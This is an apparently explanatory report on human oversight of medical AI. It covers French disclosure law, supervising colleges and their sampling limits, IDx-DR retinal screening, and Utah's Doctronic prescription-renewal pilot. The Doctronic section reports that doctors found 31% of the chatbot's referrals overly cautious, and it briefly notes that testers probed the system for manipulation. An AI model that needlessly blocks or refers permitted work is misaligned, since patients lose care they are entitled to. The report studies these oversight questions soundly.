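- A health professional who decides to use such a device for prevention, diagnosis or care makes sure that the patient has been informed of this and, where appropriate, told of the resulting interpretation.
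- The health professionals concerned are informed that the algorithm is in use, and have access to the patient data it used and to its results.
- The algorithm's designers make sure that its functioning is explainable to users.
- The health minister specifies by order which devices are covered and how professionals may use them, after consulting the health authority HAS and the data protection authority CNIL.

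The article does not mention a human guarantee. It does not set points at which people must supervise an algorithm, create a body to supervise it, or require a clinician to validate the results. Patients have no role except to receive information.

Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors, nevertheless reported that Article 17 enshrines the principle of the human guarantee. It quoted the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu, who described the principle as humans keeping control of the machine and staying at the centre of the decision. One can infer this aim from the text, since a doctor who can see the data and the results is better able to disagree with them. But a hospital could comply fully with Article 17 without anyone reviewing how the software performs.

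Earlier drafts went further than the final article. Berta (2020), in *Amendement n° 1469*, proposed that the algorithm's actions and the data behind them be traceable, and also aimed to have a health professional validate the results. The National Assembly adopted the amendment in June 2020, but neither requirement is in the final article. The 2020 version also applied to any algorithm trained on massive data, whereas the law applies only to medical devices. A doctor who describes a patient's symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot may therefore have no duty under this article to tell the patient. HAS (2026) makes no such distinction in its leaflet for patients, which says that professionals must inform them whenever they use AI in their care.

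*Amendement n° 1042* (Berta, 2021) proposed a smaller change, which would have required doctors to inform the patient beforehand ("au préalable"). Without that phrase, a radiologist could argue that mentioning the software when giving the patient the result is enough. The woman with the nodule could then have asked for a second opinion, but it would have been too late to ask for a radiologist to read her scan before seeing the rating.

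She would have learned that software had rated her nodule and what the rating was, but not necessarily how often low ratings were wrong, or that under the hospital's rule a low rating meant no follow-up. The designers' duty would not have helped her either, because "users" seems to mean clinicians, given that the article calls the patient "the person concerned".

If nobody told the woman about the software, the French rules on proof favour her. *Liability of Health Professionals Using Sensors, Telemedicine and Artificial Intelligence* explains that, since an act of 4 March 2002, doctors in a dispute have had to prove that they gave the patient the required information. Patients of public hospitals can also base a claim on missing or insufficient information. These rules developed around the general duty to explain treatments and their risks, so their application to software is less certain.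 The woman might also have to show that she would have acted differently if she had known.

The minister's order had still not been issued more than five years later. In November 2026, the implementing texts were in preparation, according to Clubic's *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*.

### What a supervising college can find

Supporters of the human guarantee want "colleges" to carry it out. These groups of clinicians and patients' representatives review an algorithm's results once it is in use. *IA et Santé* (July 2024), a policy report by the think tank Terra Nova, proposed extending colleges to hospitals and to the local networks that link doctors and other professionals outside hospitals. It suggested using quality-of-care indicators to encourage them. France Assos Santé (2025), which represents patients' associations, also wants those associations to be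 involved in introducing AI into healthcare.

Since the law doesn't mention colleges, it doesn't specify who sits on them, which cases they review, how often they meet or what they can order. There seem to be no published figures on how many errors a college has caught. An invented example shows how much these choices matter.

Suppose the lung software gives 10,000 nodules a year a low rating, and 20 of them are cancers. A college of two radiologists, a lung specialist, a nurse and two patients' representatives meets four times a year and reviews 50 randomly chosen low ratings each time. That is 200 a year, or 2% of the total. The chance that this sample includes none of the 20 cancers is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If the software got worse and missed 40 cancers a year, the chance of seeing none would still be about 45%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the original 20, the college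 would have to review about 1,400 low ratings a year.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the radiologists on the college will recognise the cancer on the scan. They should read the scan without seeing the software's rating, which may reassure them as it did the first radiologist. The patients' representatives cannot help read the scan.

Choosing cases in other ways can make a small sample more useful.

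| Cases the college reviews | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random low ratings | Faults that affect many patients | Rare errors |
| Cases in which the radiologist overruled the software | Errors that radiologists notice, and correct ratings that they wrongly reject | Errors that the radiologist shared |
| Earlier scans of patients who now have lung cancer | Cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed | Cancers that nobody has diagnosed yet, or that another hospital diagnosed |

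The woman with the nodule would probably appear only in the last group, eighteen months after her scan. That would be too late to help her, but the college could look for other patients with similar nodules and ask the hospital to scan them again.

How often the college meets also matters. If an update doubled the number of missed cancers just after a meeting, the software would rate about 2,500 more nodules as low risk before the next one, and miss about five cancers that the old version would have caught. A daily automated count of low ratings might reveal a sudden change sooner. The college could then meet when the count looked wrong instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

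A college is better suited to questions that no individual clinician can settle, such as the hospital's follow-up rule. It could review a year of results from that rule and recommend a scan after six months. Patients' representatives can help here, because the decision depends on how much extra radiation, worry and waiting people would accept to find one more cancer. The same is true of the alert threshold of a sepsis model.

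Supervision during development could achieve even more. Intensive-care doctors who reviewed Epic's flawed definition of sepsis in 2017 might have objected to it before any hospital received an alert. They would have needed only access to the developer's plans, not a large sample of patients.

### French guidance in 2025 and 2026

The French government has recommended something like this to developers. Mondaq's *Publication d'un guide d'implémentation de l'éthique dans les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* summarises 43 ethical criteria for providers of AI systems, which the government's digital health department published on 29 July 2025. One is to set up a scientific and ethics committee that, at every stage of a system's life, checks whether it is ethically acceptable. Another is to alert users who have come to depend on the system. The criteria are not binding, but the authorities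 could later make some a condition for particular benefits.

Such a committee can change the design while changes are still cheap. But the company that sets it up also chooses its members, and may prefer people who won't delay the product. The criteria would be a stronger safeguard if patients' associations and professional societies chose some of the members.

Guidance for hospitals and doctors has developed differently. In a 2025 survey of 110 French public hospitals, 65% were already using AI in their daily work. HAS added its first two criteria on AI to the hospital certification that began in September 2025. Renner, Valois and colleagues (2026) then drafted detailed guidance for HAS and CNIL, *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, which the two authorities adopted in final form on 18 November 2026.

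Under the final guide, as Clubic describes it, the professional in charge of the patient supervises and validates every decision made with an AI tool. This is the human in the loop that the human guarantee was supposed to avoid relying on. Entrevue's *Consultation médicale et intelligence artificielle* points out that the guide doesn't create new law. The guide may still influence court decisions, however. In the February draft, Renner and colleagues noted that a standard recommendation could serve as a reference in an audit, a certification or a lawsuit.

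Under the guide, each hospital or practice should also list its AI tools and update the list at least once a year, and small organisations should name a person responsible for the tools. A college would need such a list too, because it can't supervise software it doesn't know about. In one survey, 32% of French hospital staff used AI tools of their own, and a review based on what the hospital had bought would miss these tools.

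Validation by a clinician suits some software better than others. Renner and colleagues distinguish tools that assist a professional, tools that take over an administrative task, and tools that make up for missing care. The program that Matthias described, which looked for lung cancer cells in places without an expert, is of the last kind. Nobody there could validate its diagnoses, so regular review by a college elsewhere might be the only medical supervision available.

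The AI Act requires human oversight but not a college. Omeljančiuk and colleagues observe that the Act does not directly regulate the clinician. She is only the person the hospital assigns to oversight, and she depends on a system that neither she nor, often, the hospital can independently verify. A college could do part of that verification, and could report if radiologists have too little time to supervise the software. It could also help the hospital with its duty to monitor the system, though that duty does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

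### Power over the vendor, and answers for one patient

Finding a fault helps little if the college can't do anything about it. The college can advise its hospital to stop using the software, change a setting or rewrite its follow-up rule. It cannot make the developer retrain the network, and the developer may refuse to show it the test data. The hospital could address this in the purchase contract, for instance by requiring the developer to answer the college's questions within 30 days and to refund the licence fee if a serious fault remains uncorrected. A large hospital group might get these terms, but a rural clinic probably would not.

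The problem is smaller when a hospital develops its own software. EU device law allows this under strict conditions if no equivalent product on the market meets the needs of the hospital's patients. Renner and colleagues explain that the hospital is then both provider and deployer, so the people who hear the college's criticism can also change the design. Insurers might give colleges some influence over other developers. Terra Nova wants to encourage pilot schemes in which insurers consider the human guarantee when deciding whether to cover an AI system. A developer that ignored a college might then pay more for insurance.

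It is less clear who would owe the woman with the nodule an answer. Suppose the college had reviewed the software in March and found nothing wrong, and her radiologist agreed with its low rating in April. The radiologist could truthfully say that she relied on software her colleagues had approved, and the college could truthfully say that it had checked 50 other scans but never saw hers. Neither statement would tell the woman why she had been sent home without a follow-up.

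According to Renner and colleagues, French law has no special liability regime for professionals who use AI, so the ordinary rules apply and the professional remains fully responsible even when software assists her. She is responsible for how she uses the software and how much autonomy she gives it. That is fair to a doctor who chooses her own tools, but in the nodule case the hospital gave the software its autonomy by deciding that a low rating was enough to end the patient's follow-up. If a college had recommended that rule, the radiologist would be responsible for a decision made at a meeting she may not have attended.

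A hospital could avoid this by requiring one named person, such as the head of radiology, to accept or reject each of the college's recommendations in writing and to explain them to any patient they affect. The radiologist would then be accountable for how she read the scan, and the head of radiology for the rule.

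## AI that acts without a clinician's prior approval: retinal screening and prescription renewal

In most of the cases so far, a clinician stood between the software's output and the patient, even if she had little time to check it. IDx-DR, an American system that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, works without a clinician in that role. Doctronic, a chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah, is meant to do the same eventually. In October 2026, however, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

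### IDx-DR: a diagnosis without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Treatment works best before symptoms appear, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many don't get them. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, moves the examination to the primary care clinic. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she should be tested again in a year.

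The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 based on a trial that Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, published with colleagues that year. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. An independent reading centre graded more extensive photographs and scans of the same eyes without seeing the software's results. In the 819 participants whose results could be compared, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

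Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. At those rates, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 people without the disease. A specialist would examine everyone with a positive result and identify the false positives, but nobody would examine the 13 missed patients until their next test.

The best evidence since then concerns access. A randomised trial published in 2024 assigned 164 children and young adults with diabetes to either an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of those referred. The participants were aged 8 to 21, younger than the patients for whom the FDA had authorised the software. Neither trial measured whether fewer people lost their sight.

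### What the developer accepts and what stays with the clinic

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system's diagnostic performance and carries malpractice insurance. Abràmoff argues that a family doctor uses the system because she cannot make the diagnosis herself, so she can't check the result and it would be unfair to hold her liable for its mistakes. In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA) likewise called on developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure against it. The company also has a commercial reason to accept liability, since few clinics would buy a system that made them liable for diagnoses they could not assess.

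The clinic remains responsible for the steps before and after the diagnosis, which include choosing suitable patients, taking adequate photographs and making sure that people with positive results see a specialist. If a patient complains of blurred vision, for example, the clinic should send her straight to a specialist, because the system is for people without symptoms. If the clinic tests her anyway and she loses her sight after a negative result, the developer can reasonably blame the clinic.

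Accepting liability also doesn't mean paying for every missed case, because the developer could argue that misses at the rate found in the trial, about one in eight, are not a failure of performance. The patient benefits because she knows whom to ask, and the company can't reply that a doctor should have caught the error.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI products. Its terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state announced the pilot in January 2026.

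A patient confirms her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national record of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it passes the request to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the system refused its reporter's request to renew an eligible prescription and transferred the request to a video call with a doctor.

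The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excluded controlled substances and injections. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that it also excluded pain drugs, but ibuprofen and naproxen were on it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that drugs needing routine laboratory tests were excluded, but it also recommends requiring tests for patients on two drugs that were on the list, the blood thinner apixaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

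The agreement reduces human review in three phases. Doctors first check each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then check each one afterwards, and finally check a sample. The agreement requires the first phase only for the first 250 patients in total, a figure that *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives. Axios and Becker's Hospital Review, both relaying Politico, misleadingly wrote that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would have meant 2,250 reviews across the list's nine classes.

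### What 250 reviews can find

If 1 renewal in 1,000 is harmful and each patient renews one prescription, the first phase's batch of 250 has about a 22% chance of including a harmful renewal (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰). With 2,250 reviews, the chance would have been about 89%.

| Phase | What doctors review | Chance that the reviewed renewals include a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renewals for the first 250 patients, before they reach the pharmacy | 22% |
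| 2 | Renewals for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | 63% |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | 40–65% in a month with 10,000 renewals, ten of them harmful |

A first batch with no harmful renewals is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if the true rate of harm were 12 in 1,000, a batch of 250 would contain no harmful renewals about one time in 20. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, doctors would have to review about 3,000 renewals for a 95% chance that they included at least one harmful one.

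These figures also hold only if the doctor recognises every harmful renewal she sees. If she recognises only half, the 22% falls to 12%. She might well miss some, because she sees the AI's recommendation and relies on the information it gathered. If a patient has developed kidney disease but doesn't mention it, and the pharmacy record doesn't show it, the doctor and the AI will make the same mistake.

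Review protects patients less in the later phases. In the first phase, a doctor who spots a dangerous renewal can stop it. In the second, she can call the patient, who may have taken only a few tablets. By the time of a monthly check, a patient with a 30-day supply may have finished it. A 10% sample also leaves nine out of ten harmful renewals unchecked. Sampling can show that the system has become worse, but it protects few of the patients whose renewals were harmful.

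The first phase is still useful for finding common faults. If the system failed to ask about pregnancy, 250 reviews would probably reveal it. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the system must reach before it advances, so state officials have to judge whether the system is safe enough.

### Results so far

The status report in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, from about three months after the launch, mentions no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

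Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. They wanted more information for the other 9%. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Utah's AI office welcomed the caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more.

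The state also reported that at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The scoring favored the AI, because when the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and the AI got credit if the second one approved. Unless approvals also got a second review, this step could only raise the score. A fairer method would also send a random sample of approvals to a second doctor.

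The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Agreement between a doctor and the AI also doesn't establish what happened to the patients. Finding that out would require following them for some months after the renewal.

### Objections from doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or the patient may have started another drug. Without that review, a patient could stay on an unsuitable treatment for years.

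The state refused a day later. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This addressed the worry about patients in the first phase, but not about what would follow.

In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reports the AMA's warning that "prescription renewals aren’t routine checkboxes". Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania thought Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

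Bressman's objection concerns the main difference between Doctronic and IDx-DR, which is the evidence for each. The FDA reviewed a trial of IDx-DR doing its intended job in the kind of clinic that would use it. Doctronic's application relied on its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the system's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2% of cases. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner, and no independent reviewers had checked the study.

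The FDA told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for permission. They regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. The federal exemption for decision support does not seem to fit, because it is meant for tools whose recommendations a health professional can review. Patients in Utah are therefore taking part in testing that would normally be done before the AI went into use.

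There is a reasonable case for running the renewal system. According to the state's memorandum, doctors who cover for colleagues often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. An estimated 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and people who run out of medicine can be harmed. The system should therefore be compared with the care that patients actually get. But the state concedes in its memorandum that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her, while a text-based system can do neither. It also concedes that a patient's past records matter most in long-term illness.

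### Changes since the launch

In May, the state's AI office proposed that Doctronic drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the drugs it renews, and question patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal. Any warning sign would send the request to a doctor. These patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The office decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record, but it wanted Doctronic to recommend either sharing the record or a free video appointment, and to record why patients declined.

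The State of Utah's slides for the licensing board list one drug removed from the pilot, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) mentions two, and Perrone mentions several. The state has also set up a joint working group with the board.

In October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes one that renews prescriptions, one that plans exercises for pelvic floor disorders, and one, by Nolla Health, that issues first prescriptions for acne. HealthDay reports that a doctor reviews Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then checks at least 10% a month. The first batch is smaller than Doctronic's, which makes sense if the worst likely outcome is irritated skin. Requiring the same number of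 reviews for everything from vitamins to blood thinners is harder to justify. This time, the company met the licensing board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

### Who answers for a harmful renewal

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to the same standard as a doctor. The agreement with the state doesn't require insurance, but it preserves patients' right to sue. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who had a stroke after a wrong renewal might therefore have faced an insured company that denied owing her anything. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The state's slides list updated liability terms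 among the improvements but don't give the new wording.

The contract also allows a clinician to be responsible in name only. It protects a doctor from professional discipline, but not from lawsuits, if she is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. Once the system acts alone, a patient could sue a doctor whose name was on the prescription but who had never seen the request. She would be a clearer example of a "liability sink" than the British doctors whom Lawton and colleagues described, because she would have had no recommendation to reject. TechTarget quotes a related criticism by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

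### Whether anyone is in control

Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose that meaningful human control requires a clinician to judge each case. By that standard, neither system is under such control once it works alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions of tracking and tracing don't require case-by-case judgment, and there is a good case that IDx-DR meets them. Its task is narrow, its error rates are known for its intended patients, and its developer understands it and accepts the blame for its diagnoses.

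Doctronic has a weaker claim to meaningful human control. The system can respond only to the information it receives, and it may not receive a new diagnosis recorded at another clinic. It is also harder to name a person who understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for them. The company knows the software best but tried to disclaim liability, while the state can stop the pilot but depends largely on the company's reports. Better access to records and clear terms on liability would help. A hurried doctor's approval in Phase One doesn't solve the problem, because the doctor may know less about the system's faults than the company or the state does.

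Removing the clinician's review can make responsibility clearer than keeping a nominal one. With IDx-DR, the developer is responsible for the diagnosis and the clinic for the follow-up. The developer also pays for its own mistakes, so it has a reason to reduce them. This works only if the developer accepts liability and can afford the damages. A small company that loses one large lawsuit may be unable to compensate the next patient it harms.

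When AI acts without a clinician, the patient may lose the chance that someone notices another health problem, which money does not replace. A specialist looking for diabetic eye damage may also notice signs of glaucoma or a tumour, which IDx-DR was not built to find. A doctor renewing a blood pressure prescription in person may notice that the patient has lost weight or seems confused. Accuracy figures for retinopathy detection or prescription renewals would not include these missed problems.

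How much is lost depends on what care the patient would otherwise have had. The young people in the 2024 trial who would have skipped the examination would not have seen a specialist anyway. A doctor who approves renewals from a queue won't notice weight loss either. But a patient who used to see her doctor twice a year for a new prescription may stop going once a chatbot renews it in minutes. Utah's limit on renewals without a visit is meant to prevent this.

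Doctors could find some of the problems that the software never looked for if they examined a sample of patients as well as rereading the AI's cases. A clinic could send a random sample of patients with negative retinal results for a full eye examination, and Doctronic could offer a random sample of its patients an appointment with blood tests. This would cost more than reading transcripts, and some patients would decline.
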